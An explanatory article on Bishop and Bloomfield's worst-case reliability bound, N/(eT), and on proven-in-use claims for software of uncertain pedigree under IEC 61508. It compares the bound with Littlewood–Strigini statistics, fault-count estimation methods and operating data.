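# Bishop and Bloomfield on proven-in-use claims and software of uncertain pedigree

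## What is software of uncertain pedigree, and what does a record of use prove?

Software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP) is existing software with an unknown or poorly documented development history. Engineers who build safety-related systems often have to decide whether they can rely on it. Suppose one of them wants to use a widely sold industrial controller in the shutdown system of a chemical plant. The supplier won't release the source code or the design documents, but it will disclose how many units it has sold and which faults customers have reported. The controller has sold well for ten years, and customers have reported few faults. Most people would find that record somewhat reassuring, but an assessor needs to know how much confidence it justifies, in a form that can be compared with a numerical safety target.

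Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked on this problem at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, and at City, University of London. In 1996 they published a worst-case limit on the failure rate of software that has been in use for a known time. In 2001 they and their colleagues wrote two reports on software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP) for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

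*Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, a short introduction to the HSE study by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, lists four forms of SOUP: components that become part of a program, such as graphics libraries; standalone tools such as compilers; operating systems, web servers and database engines; and complete systems of hardware and software, such as the programmable controller above. Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products are often SOUP. They cut development costs, and some systems may be impracticable to build in time without them. Heavy use can also improve software, because users report faults and the developers correct them. But the buyer usually gets a black box, often with extra functions that the safety system doesn't need and that could interfere with it.

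HSE wanted to know how engineers could use such components and still comply with IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. According to Adelard's *Reports* page, one of the 2001 reports covers the evidence likely to exist for a software component, and the other covers how to build that evidence into a safety argument under the standard. HSE published both reports as the authors' opinions, which did not necessarily reflect its policy, and not as regulation. It invited comments and proposed to issue its own guidance.

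### Faults, failures and safety integrity levels

A fault is a mistake in the software that can cause failures. A failure is an occasion when the software behaves wrongly in operation. Whether a fault causes failures depends on where the software is used. For example, if a controller mishandles negative temperatures, every copy has the same fault, but a copy in a heated building will never fail from this fault, while one outdoors may fail every winter.

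The two sites differ in their operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or demand occurs in actual use. A failure rate therefore applies to a program under a particular profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and said that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in a different one.

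IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a range of tolerable dangerous failure rates. The standard expresses these as the probability of failure per demand for a function that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown, and as the rate per hour for one that works continuously.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
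| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One of Adelard's examples is an advisory program for people who handle explosive dusts. It had to meet SIL 2, which allows a dangerous answer between once in a hundred and once in a thousand consultations.

Developers of new software normally meet a SIL by following the development methods the standard recommends for that level. A buyer of SOUP can't show that anybody followed them. The standard's alternative is to claim that a component is "proven in use", meaning that it is fit for a safety role because of its operating record.

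### The conditions for a proven-in-use claim

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, explained the conditions in a 2005 text. The controls manufacturer Omron reprints it in its online knowledge base. Whoever makes the claim has to show that:

- the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or sufficiently close;
- if they differ in any way, analysis and testing make undiscovered faults unlikely enough for the SIL in question;
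- the claimed failure rate has a sufficient statistical basis;
- the collection of failure data was adequate;
- the assessment of the evidence allows for the component's complexity and novelty, its share of the risk reduction, and the consequences if it fails;
- the new system uses only those functions and interfaces of the component that meet these requirements.

Even a successful claim replaces only the design requirements against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design. The engineer must still, for example, calculate the rate of random hardware failures and satisfy the rules on hardware architecture. A separate clause lets engineers reuse existing software with no operating history if they analyse and test it instead.

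The 61508 Association, an industry body, lists the evidence needed to meet these conditions in its *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) and describes the requirements as "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs recorded hours in use, a formal data collection system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, evidence that the applications are clearly comparable, records of firmware revisions, and evidence about the manufacturer's quality management. The engineer with sales figures and a fault list has almost none of this. Sales figures don't show how many hours the units ran, and customers' complaints may omit which version failed or whether the failure was dangerous.

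The edition in force dates from 2010. It offers three routes for existing software. The second is proven in use, but for details of that route the edition refers to Part 2 of the standard, which excludes software. The IEC fixed this with a separate specification, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), which sets requirements written for software and allows proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

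A third edition of the standard is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Voting on its software part closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC had not published that part by early December. The new text includes the 2016 requirements and extends them to the two higher levels of "systematic capability", the standard's grading of how far a component can be trusted to be free of design mistakes. The IEC has also revised the annex on proven in use, adding explanations and examples.

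### How much a clean record is worth

When the record contains no failures, a standard calculation addresses the condition about a "sufficient statistical basis". If the software fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours of operation, summed over all copies in use, is e^(−λT). This chance is about 5% when λ is 3/T and smaller when λ is higher, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/T.

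*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) compares these figures with the SIL targets. A failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, takes about 3 million failure-free hours to demonstrate. That is about 340 years for one copy, or four months for a thousand copies running day and night. SIL 3 requires 30 million hours and SIL 4 requires 300 million. By the same reasoning, for functions that act on demand, a limit of one failure per thousand demands requires 3,000 failure-free demands.

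A mass-market product can plausibly reach these numbers. A hundred thousand copies in constant use pass 3 million hours in little more than a day. The numbers are much harder to reach for specialised software, even if it has been in use for decades. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, recalled a case he had studied for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner argued that their software suited new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years of continuous running is about 440,000 hours. For a single copy, that supports a limit of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. The company would have needed many copies, with good records for each, to support a much lower limit.

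A confidence level describes how surprising the record would be if the software were worse than claimed. Someone about to switch the system on may prefer a direct answer: how likely is it to survive the next t hours? Littlewood and Strigini worked this out with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the record. They described the prior belief with two numbers, a and b. After T failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another t is

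R(t) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula shrinks to

R(t) = T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. To be 90% sure that it will run for the next 1,000 hours without failing, the observer must already have seen 9,000 hours without a failure. The two approaches also agree, because with the same initial ignorance, the Bayesian calculation leaves a 5% probability that the failure rate is above 3/T.

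Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with extreme targets, such as the 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour quoted for civil aircraft. An observer with no prior belief would have to see 10⁹ hours without a failure, more than 100,000 years for one copy, to have even odds that the software would survive another 10⁹ hours. A strong prior belief would shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

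Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good pedigree would supply the belief. If a development method has met its target on all of n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. That is a lot for a system that is supposed to fail no more than once in a million hours. A pedigree would therefore be useful to the buyer of SOUP, but perhaps less decisive than it sounds.

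### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Both formulas assume that the software has not changed, the new operational profile matches the old one, and somebody noticed every failure. All three assumptions are questionable when the data come from field records.

The effect of missed failures is the easiest to quantify. If users report only one failure in ten, and report at random, an empty fault list supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 30/T instead of 3/T, so supporting the same limit takes ten times as many hours of use. A supplier's list of complaints doesn't show what fraction of failures users reported.

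The profile causes more trouble. Ladkin and Littlewood described software that doesn't perform its critical function while in maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier reasonably leaves this mode out of its operating records because it isn't normal operation. A buyer who doesn't know about the mode then installs the software where that combination occasionally arises, and the software fails despite its excellent record. They concluded that the two distributions of inputs must be identical, not just "very similar".

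Ladkin and Littlewood applied this to a client who wanted to use a real-time operating system at SIL 3 and had logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours, more than three times what the 95% rule requires. An operating system retains information as it runs, so its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since start-up. The relevant "input" is then the whole timed sequence of events from start-up to shutdown, and such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how the client would show that future use matched the record. The mathematics fits better where software returns to a known starting state after each use, as many nuclear protection systems do.

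An approximate answer doesn't require identical profiles, a condition that, taken literally, would rule out nearly every claim about an operating system. If the new site differs only in producing an unfamiliar input once in 100,000 hours, that input can add at most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. That rate might be tolerable at SIL 1, but it is a hundred times the maximum allowed at SIL 3. The profiles therefore have to match down to events as rare as the failures the engineer wants to rule out, and few sites keep records detailed enough to show that they do.

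The argument also assumes that the software stays the same. Suppliers fix the faults that customers report, and each fix produces a slightly different program, so strictly the operating time T goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini had good reason to be this strict, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. Only a long failure-free run afterwards can give confidence that a fix hasn't done this.

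Still, going back to zero throws information away. If the fixes work, the program has fewer faults than before, and years of use have not triggered most of those that remain. Littlewood and Strigini showed the pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, its estimated mean time to failure (MTTF) rose from about 289 units of running time to 1,054, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one brings a smaller improvement. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

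The 3/T rule treats a program with ten years of repairs the same as one released on the day of the last repair. Bishop and Bloomfield asked what more an assessor could say if the supplier fixes faults as they appear and someone can estimate how many the program had at the start.

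## How does the 1996 bound turn hours of use into a failure rate?

To predict how much software will improve, engineers usually fit a curve to its past failures and extend it. According to Adelard's *Research papers* page, this works reasonably well over short periods but loses its predictive power when the operating time grows by orders of magnitude. In *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) showed that the expected failure rate is at most N/(eT), where N is the number of faults present when the counted period of use begins, T is the operating time since then, and e is about 2.718. This bound does not use the failure history. For example, a program that started with ten faults and has run for a million hours has an expected failure rate of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

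Suppliers soon fix the faults that cause frequent failures, and a fault that almost never causes one adds very little to the failure rate, even if it lasts for decades. The worst faults are somewhere in between, and the bound comes from calculating how much they can add to that rate.

### Deriving the bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, listed four assumptions:

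- fixing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others;
- each fault has a constant failure rate, which requires a stable operational profile;
- the faults fail on different inputs, so the program's failure rate is the sum of their rates;
- as soon as a fault causes a failure, someone notices and fixes it.

Assuming that the faults cause failures on different inputs does no harm, because if two faults sometimes cause a failure on the same input, the sum counts that failure twice and overstates the rate. Assuming that faults are fixed immediately and perfectly is much less realistic. Some fixes introduce new faults, and according to Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, these can alter the bound and make the failure rate rise and fall in a saw-tooth pattern.

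Now take a single fault with failure rate λ. The chance that it causes no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). In that case nobody has found it, and its rate is still λ. Otherwise someone has fixed it, and its rate is zero. The fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is therefore

λ × e^(−λT)

Nobody knows λ for an undiscovered fault, but this expression has a maximum. Its derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. At that point the contribution is 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T. These are the figures after 10,000 hours:

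| Fault's failure rate per hour | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.000037 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.90 | 0.000009 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.000001 |

After 10,000 hours of use, the worst fault is one that causes a failure once every 10,000 hours on average. By 100,000 hours, that fault has almost certainly been removed, and the worst is one that causes a failure once every 100,000 hours.

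Each of the N faults contributes at most 1/(eT) to the failure rate, so together they contribute at most N/(eT). Bishop proved the same limit for software that acts on demand. After T demands, the probability of failure on the next one is below N/(eT).

To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, a program needs about 368,000 hours of use for each initial fault. With ten faults, that is 3.7 million hours, slightly more than the 3 million failure-free hours that the 3/T rule requires. But the 3.7 million hours may include failures, provided that the supplier fixed the faults that caused them. The count doesn't restart after each fix. On the day of release, an assessor can also calculate the bound for any future date, since it doesn't depend on what users observe.

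For most programs the bound is pessimistic. It assumes that all N faults have the worst possible rate for the time the assessor chooses, but the rates of real faults differ by orders of magnitude, and only some are near the worst rate at any one time. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), Bishop and Bloomfield derived a tighter bound for faults whose rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. The tighter bound is N/(2.5σT), where σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms. In data they cite for operating systems from IBM and Stratus, σ was between about 2.6 and 3.5, which makes this bound two to three times lower than the 1996 one.

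### Slow diagnosis

Suppliers often need several failure reports before they find a fault. Bishop and Bloomfield represented this with d, the number of failures a fault causes before someone diagnoses and fixes it. Someone then finds a fault at the rate λ/d instead of λ, so its chance of lasting T hours rises to e^(−λT/d). Its contribution now peaks at λ = d/T, where it is d/(eT). For N faults the limit is Nd/(eT), which in terms of the mean time to failure (MTTF) is

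MTTF ≥ eT/(Nd)

Strictly, d is an average in this formula, because a constant rate of λ/d means that every failure has the same chance, 1/d, of leading to a fix. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) split this chance into the probability of diagnosing the fault and the probability of repairing it correctly. He set the combined probability at 0.1, or d = 10, for a hypothetical aircraft system, because engineers have to reconstruct a dangerous failure from flight recordings.

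The exact pattern of failures before a fix matters somewhat. If the supplier always needed exactly ten failures to find a fault, the worst contribution would be about 5.8/T, compared with 3.7/T from the formula. (This calculation is not Bishop and Bloomfield's.) Delay also matters when many copies are in use, because other copies can fail while the supplier works on the fix. In Bishop's aircraft example, a single fault causes ten failures on average if the airlines ground the fleet after each failure. If the aircraft keep flying and each fix takes three months, the fault causes up to 21 failures.

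Suppose that the industrial controller began with 100 faults, that the supplier needs ten failures on average to fix each one, and that 2,000 units have run for five years. That is 10,000 device-years, so

MTTF ≥ (2.718 × 10,000)/(100 × 10) ≈ 27 years

The corresponding failure rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within the SIL 1 range even if every failure is dangerous. If the supplier had fixed every fault after one failure, the limit would be 270 years, in the SIL 2 range. Good fault reporting and diagnosis can therefore be worth as much as ten times the operating experience.

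### New releases

An upgrade that adds functions also adds faults, and those faults have had little use. Bishop and colleagues wrote ΔN for the number of new faults and Δt for the operating time since the upgrade. The new faults alone limit the guaranteed MTTF to

eΔt/(ΔN × d)

Suppose the controller's supplier issues a release with 20 new faults. After 18 days, the 2,000 units have run it for a total of about 100 device-years. The new faults alone reduce the guaranteed MTTF from 27 years to 1.4 years, which corresponds to a failure rate eight times the maximum for SIL 1. Including the old faults reduces the guaranteed MTTF to 1.3 years.

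The bound recovers slowly, taking about 5,600 more device-years, or almost three years for 2,000 units, to return to 27 years. If the supplier adds 20 faults with a new release every year, the bound never returns to 27 years and slowly worsens. Bishop and colleagues concluded that a product that keeps gaining functions does not become more reliable overall and may become less reliable over the long term. The ten years of sales in the supplier's brochure may therefore be weak evidence of reliability, and the buyer should ask how long the current functions have been in use.

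### The chance of surviving a further period

In their 2002 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield directly calculated the survival probability, which is the chance of running for another t hours without failing. Treating the bound as a constant failure rate gives too pessimistic a result over long periods, because the fault may already have gone.

Take one fault again. With probability 1 − e^(−λT), it has already caused a failure and someone has fixed it, so the program can't fail any more. With probability e^(−λT), it is still there, and then the program survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Together these give

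R = 1 − e^(−λT) + e^(−λT) × e^(−λt)

The survival probability R is lowest when λ = ln(1 + t/T)/t, which is close to 1/T when t is short. Substituting this value gives the worst case:

R ≥ 1 − (t/(T + t)) × (T/(T + t))^(T/t)

When t equals T, the right-hand side is 1 − ½ × ½, or 0.75. For N faults, the whole expression is raised to the power N. The table compares the resulting chances of survival with the Littlewood–Strigini formula, T/(T + t). The rows for N below 1 cover programs that may have no fault.

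| | t = 0.1T | t = T | t = 10T | t = 100T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0.1 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 90.5% |
| N = 0.5 | 98.2% | 87.5% | 64.2% | 52.7% |
| N = 1 | 96.5% | 75% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| N = 2 | 93.1% | 56.2% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| N = 5 | 83.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% | 0.00005% |
| Littlewood–Strigini | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% | 1% |

Two of the figures for N = 1 differ from the published table. The paper's formula gives 28.5% for t = 10T and 5.5% for t = 100T, where the table has the equivalent of 26.5% and 55%.

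Bishop and Bloomfield also calculated how much prior use a program needs for an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. With one initial fault it needs 298 hours, with two it needs 821, and with five it needs 2,437. Under the Littlewood–Strigini formula, it needs 1,000 hours regardless of the number of faults. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore recommended using the failure-free record instead when the number of initial faults is large.

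If the program has failed during use, the Littlewood–Strigini formula counts only the time since the last failure, T₀, and gives an expected failure rate of 1/T₀. The 1996 bound still counts all of T. The two are equal when N = eT/T₀. For a program that has been in use for ten years and last failed a year ago, the 1996 bound is lower if the program started with fewer than 27 faults. Unlike the 3/T rule, the 1996 bound takes account of past repairs, but it depends on those repairs having worked.

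### Programs that may have no fault

A small safety program may well have no dangerous faults. Suppose nine out of ten programs developed in a certain way have none, and the tenth has one. The expected number of dangerous faults per program is 0.1. Bishop and Bloomfield called this a fractional defect, which means the same as a "fractional fault count". The term can also apply to a program with several faults if few of them are dangerous. They mention safety systems in which only 3% to 10% of the faults were dangerous, so ten faults in such a system would include 0.3 to 1 dangerous faults on average.

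With at most one fault, the chance of failure is the chance for N = 1 multiplied by N. The survival probability at t = T is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975. It never falls below 0.9, because nine programs in ten have no fault, whereas the survival probability given by the Littlewood–Strigini formula falls towards zero as t increases.

An assessor who is unsure how many faults there are can put the average of the estimates into the formula for N faults. Bishop and Bloomfield proved that this never overstates the survival probability. For an average of 0.1 faults, the formula gives a survival probability of 0.972 at t = T, almost the same as before.

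These high figures depend far more on the estimate of N than on the record of use. If N is 0.5 or less, the formula gives even a program that has never run at least an even chance of surviving any period. Bishop and Bloomfield saw this danger and suggested that it might be best always to test for N = 1, even with a strong belief that there is no fault. A single dangerous failure also disproves an estimate of 0.1, because it shows that the program had at least one fault. Their method has no standard way of revising N after such a failure.

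### An average over what might have happened

N/(eT) is a limit on an average, taken before anyone knows whether each fault has caused a failure. A fault with the worst rate, 1/T, has a 63% chance of being found and fixed within T hours, which leaves a failure rate of zero, and a 37% chance of remaining with a rate of 1/T. The average is 0.37/T, but the program never has that rate. *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, gives eT/N as a conservative bound on the MTTF without mentioning that it rests on an average, so a reader could easily take it for a guarantee about a particular program.

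The average is a better guide to the actual failure rate when there are many faults. If N faults all have the rate 1/T, each has a 37% chance of remaining, and the standard deviation of the total failure rate is about 0.48√N/T. The 2002 paper gives it as √N/(eT), or 0.37√N/T, which is too low. The correction makes little difference for large N. With 100 faults, the average is 37/T, and the rate has a 98% chance of being below about 46/T, instead of 44/T. With a single fault, an assessor who wants 95% confidence can only claim a rate below 3/T, which is eight times the bound, because a fault with a rate of 3/T has a 5% chance of going unnoticed for T hours.

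The 2002 paper's assumptions imply a further problem with failure-free records, which the paper doesn't address. Suppose a program certainly has one fault and has run for T hours without failing. Nobody fixes a fault before it causes a failure, so this one must still be there. The 0.37/T bound no longer applies, because it depends on the 63% of cases in which the fault has already been fixed. If the fault's failure rate was 1/T at the start, it is still 1/T. A failure followed by a successful fix would have been better, because it would have removed the only fault.

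The comparison at t = T is therefore unfair for N = 1, because the Littlewood–Strigini figure of 50% applies to a program that has not failed, while the 75% figure is an average over programs that have failed and programs that have not. At the fault rate that produces 75%, half the programs still have the fault after T hours, and each of these has a 50% chance of surviving the next T hours.

For a fractional fault count, a clean record makes it more likely that there was never a fault, but it also rules out the cases in which there was one and someone fixed it. With N = 0.1 and a fault rate of 1/T, the chance that the fault is present after T failure-free hours is 0.037/(0.9 + 0.037), or 0.039. The expected failure rate is therefore 0.039/T, slightly above the bound's 0.037/T. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of N, using the worst possible fault rate in each case and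 assuming at most one fault.

| N | 1996 bound | Highest expected rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037/T | 0.039/T |
| 0.5 | 0.18/T | 0.28/T |
| 0.9 | 0.33/T | 1.1/T |
| 1 | 0.37/T | no limit |

The correction grows from negligible when a fault is unlikely to large when one is nearly certain. The correction matters much less for programs with many faults. With nine or more faults, N/(eT) is higher than the 3/T that a clean record alone supports, so the bound is no longer the more optimistic of the two.

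Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, solved the corresponding problem for survival. They start with a prior probability that the software has no fault, update it using the failure-free record, and then find the failure rate that makes survival least likely. At t = T, their formula gives a survival probability of at least 0.974 if the prior is 0.9, and at least 0.83 if it is 0.5. The 2002 formula gives 0.975 and 0.875. An assessor with an empty fault list should use the 2013 figures, because they apply to software that has not failed.

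## Can the number of faults be known well enough for the bound to be useful?

The 1996 bound is proportional to the number of faults, N, so an assessor who counts only a third of the faults will claim a bound that is a third of the correct value. The bound's reliability depends mostly on how well the assessor can estimate N.

### Estimating the number of faults

The quickest way to estimate the number of faults is to multiply the size of the program by a typical fault density. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, put the density for good commercial practice at 3 faults per thousand lines of code, which gives 3,000 faults in a program of a million lines. A buyer who knows only the size of a SOUP program can still do this calculation, but the result may be very inaccurate. The same article describes a 200,000-line system that had only 0.1 to 0.2 faults per thousand lines left when operational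 testing began, which is 15 to 30 times lower than the general figure.

Developers who record which parts of the code their tests have run can better estimate how many faults remain. *Estimating Residual Faults from Code Coverage* (Bishop, 2002) justifies a simple extrapolation in which, if tests have run 80% of the code and found eight faults, about two more remain in the other 20%. The developers first have to identify code that can never run, such as checks for impossible values, or their estimate will include faults that could never cause a failure.

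Bishop, in *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, tried a version of this on the control logic of an industrial machine, with 36 inputs and 10 outputs. He measured coverage by listing the ways in which changing one input can switch one output. About 220,000 tests by the customer covered 195 of the 236 combinations, or 82.6%, and the customer's testing found six faults. His formula for the remaining faults was

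N = N₀ × U^F

where N₀ is the number of faults before testing, U is the uncovered proportion (0.174 here), and F describes how readily the tests reveal faults. F can be above 1 because one fault may affect several combinations, and a test of any of them can reveal it. With N₀ = 6 and F = 1.8, N is 0.26, so there is at least a 74% chance that no fault remains. With F = 1, N is about 1, which supports no such claim. Bishop chose 1.8 because it best fitted the discovery of the same six faults. About a million further tests of the corrected logic found nothing, which is encouraging, but they would probably also have missed a sufficiently rare fault.

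A third approach is to track faults through development. In Bloomfield and Guerra's "barrier model", described in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, each phase of development creates some faults, and each review or test catches a fraction of those that reach it. Suppose programmers make 10 coding mistakes per thousand lines. If code review catches 70% of them and testing catches 60% of the rest, then 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2 faults remain. If both catch 90%, only 0.1 remain. Both pairs of figures are within the industry ranges that Bloomfield and Guerra collected. The better process leaves a twelfth as many faults, but it finds 9.9 instead of 8.8, a difference few people would notice in the project's records. A supplier's count of the faults it found during development is therefore weak evidence of how many are left.

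Bloomfield and Guerra applied the model to two projects at a company that makes safety-critical systems. For a program of about 1,500 lines, they used the quality records to find where each fault arose and what caught it. Design and code reviews had caught at most about 30% of the faults that reached them, far below the industry figures. Seven variants of the model, using different mixes of company and published data, predicted between 0.95 and 2.7 remaining faults per thousand lines. They then used the rates from this program to predict the remaining faults in a larger program of 12,500 lines, about 2,500 of them new. The middle estimate was about 4 faults, with even odds that the number was between 2 and 7, and 5 turned up in the field.

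That is a good result, but it comes from only one project, and more faults may have appeared later. Bloomfield and Guerra also reported that models based on general industry data came within a factor of two or three of models based on detailed company data. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with the true number of faults. Bloomfield and Guerra suggested that general data could give "some indication" of the quality of a COTS product, but the buyer would have to guess which reviews and tests the supplier had carried out, so the range would be wider.

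Underestimating N does little harm if the missed faults very rarely cause failures. After 10,000 hours of use, a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years contributes about 1/1,600 of what the bound allows for each fault. Missing faults whose failure rates are near 1/T is more damaging.

### Comparing the bound with operating records

When Bishop and Bloomfield published the bound in 1996, they compared it with a range of industrial and experimental data and reported that it appeared to agree. Bloomfield and Guerra later wrote that the bound can be extremely pessimistic, but in many cases is within a factor of 3 to 10 of the achieved failure rate. The log-normal version explains part of the gap. It requires σ, the spread of the failure rates, but Bishop and Bloomfield found that σ varies fairly little. A 10,000-line program had a σ of about 2.4, not far below the values for operating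 systems that are probably at least a hundred times larger.

Bishop plotted the bound and the achieved MTTF of a commercial teleswitch, a remotely controlled switch, against its hours of use. He set N at 50% more than the number of faults already reported, so the plot tests how reliability grows with use but not whether anyone could have predicted N. The MTTF dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. Bishop suggested that the teleswitch might have moved from field trials into full operation then, which would have changed its operational profile.

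The 200,000-line system from the 2005 article is a better test, because the estimate of N relied only on faults found earlier. Its developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the trend in these discoveries, Bishop and his colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 faults remained, including one or two dangerous ones. The final tests lasted 1,060 hours, so with 40 faults

MTTF ≥ (2.718 × 1,060)/40 ≈ 72 hours

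and with 20 faults the limit is 144 hours. The equipment then ran for another 3,000 hours and revealed seven faults, or one every 430 hours. This is three to six times better than the bound, and Bishop concluded that the predictions do appear conservative if the remaining faults can be estimated correctly.

The comparison is too generous, though, because the limit of 72 to 144 hours applies at the start of the 3,000 hours and rises as people find and fix faults. A constant MTTF of 72 to 144 hours would produce 21 to 42 failures in that time, slightly more than the estimated number of faults in the whole program.

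It is fairer to ask how many different faults should have appeared, at worst. The survival formula that Bishop and Bloomfield published in 2002 gives the answer. For any fault, the chance that it causes no failure in the first 1,060 hours but does cause one in the next 3,000 is at most

(3,000/4,060) × (1,060/4,060)^(1,060/3,000) ≈ 0.46

At worst, then, 0.46N faults should have appeared on average, which is 9 to 18. (This calculation is not Bishop's.) The actual number, seven, is still lower, but by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 instead of 3 to 6. At the lower end, chance could explain the shortfall. If the program had 20 faults, all with the worst possible rate, seven or fewer would appear about 22% of the time.

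The equipment had no dangerous failures in the 3,000 hours, but this is weak evidence too. A single dangerous fault with the worst rate would have a 54% chance of causing no failure in that time, and two such faults would have a 29% chance.

### How few faults the SILs allow

Bishop also used the bound in reverse to calculate the number of dangerous faults, N, that a program can have and still meet each SIL. He assumed 10,000 hours of realistic testing, with every fault fixed after one failure. N must then be at most e × λ × 10,000, where λ is the highest dangerous failure rate that the SIL permits.

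| Level | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Dangerous faults allowed | Required chance of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

For SIL 4, a developer would have to believe that only about one in 3,700 similar programs contains a dangerous fault, and nobody has records of that many similar programs to support the belief. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledged that it is hard to be sure an estimate of N is accurate, especially when N is below one.

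The 200,000-line system fell far short of even SIL 1, although its developers had followed a process that complied with that level. With one or two dangerous faults and 1,060 hours of testing, its predicted MTTF for dangerous failures was 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The system still met its own safety requirements because other safeguards limited the effects of its failures. Bishop concluded that the standard has no technical basis for linking its recommended methods to particular failure rates. He estimated that the same process would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults in a smaller program of 10,000 lines, few enough for SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing.

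These limits rise in proportion to the hours of field use. After 10 million hours, the bound allows about 270 dangerous faults at SIL 1 and 0.27 at SIL 4, or a tenth of these numbers if the supplier needs ten failures to fix each fault. The buyer of a mass-market product therefore needs only a rough estimate of N at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 still has to argue that there is probably no dangerous fault at all.

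### When the operational profile changes

Those hours only count in full if the software will be used as it was before. In his 2002 paper on rescaling, Bishop calculated how much the bound should rise if the profile changes. He assumed that each fault is in a single block of code, that any line is equally likely to contain it, and that it causes failures in proportion to how often its block runs. The bound then has to be multiplied by

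S = Σ (L(j)/L) × (q′(j)/q(j))

where L(j) is the length of block j, L is the length of the program, and q(j) and q′(j) are how often the block runs under the old and new profiles.

For example, a program might have three blocks of ten lines, one that always runs and two branches, only one of which is taken on each run. At the old site it took the first branch 99% of the time, and at the new site it takes each branch half the time. The rate of use is unchanged for the first block, roughly halves for the first branch, and rises fiftyfold for the second. The average of 1, 0.51 and 50 is about 17, so the bound is about 17 times as high at the new site. Moving from the even split to the uneven one would leave the bound unchanged, because the increase in one branch's use would offset the decrease in the other's. Bishop called a profile with this property "fair". He thought real programs could rarely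 have a perfectly fair profile, because of loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on each other.

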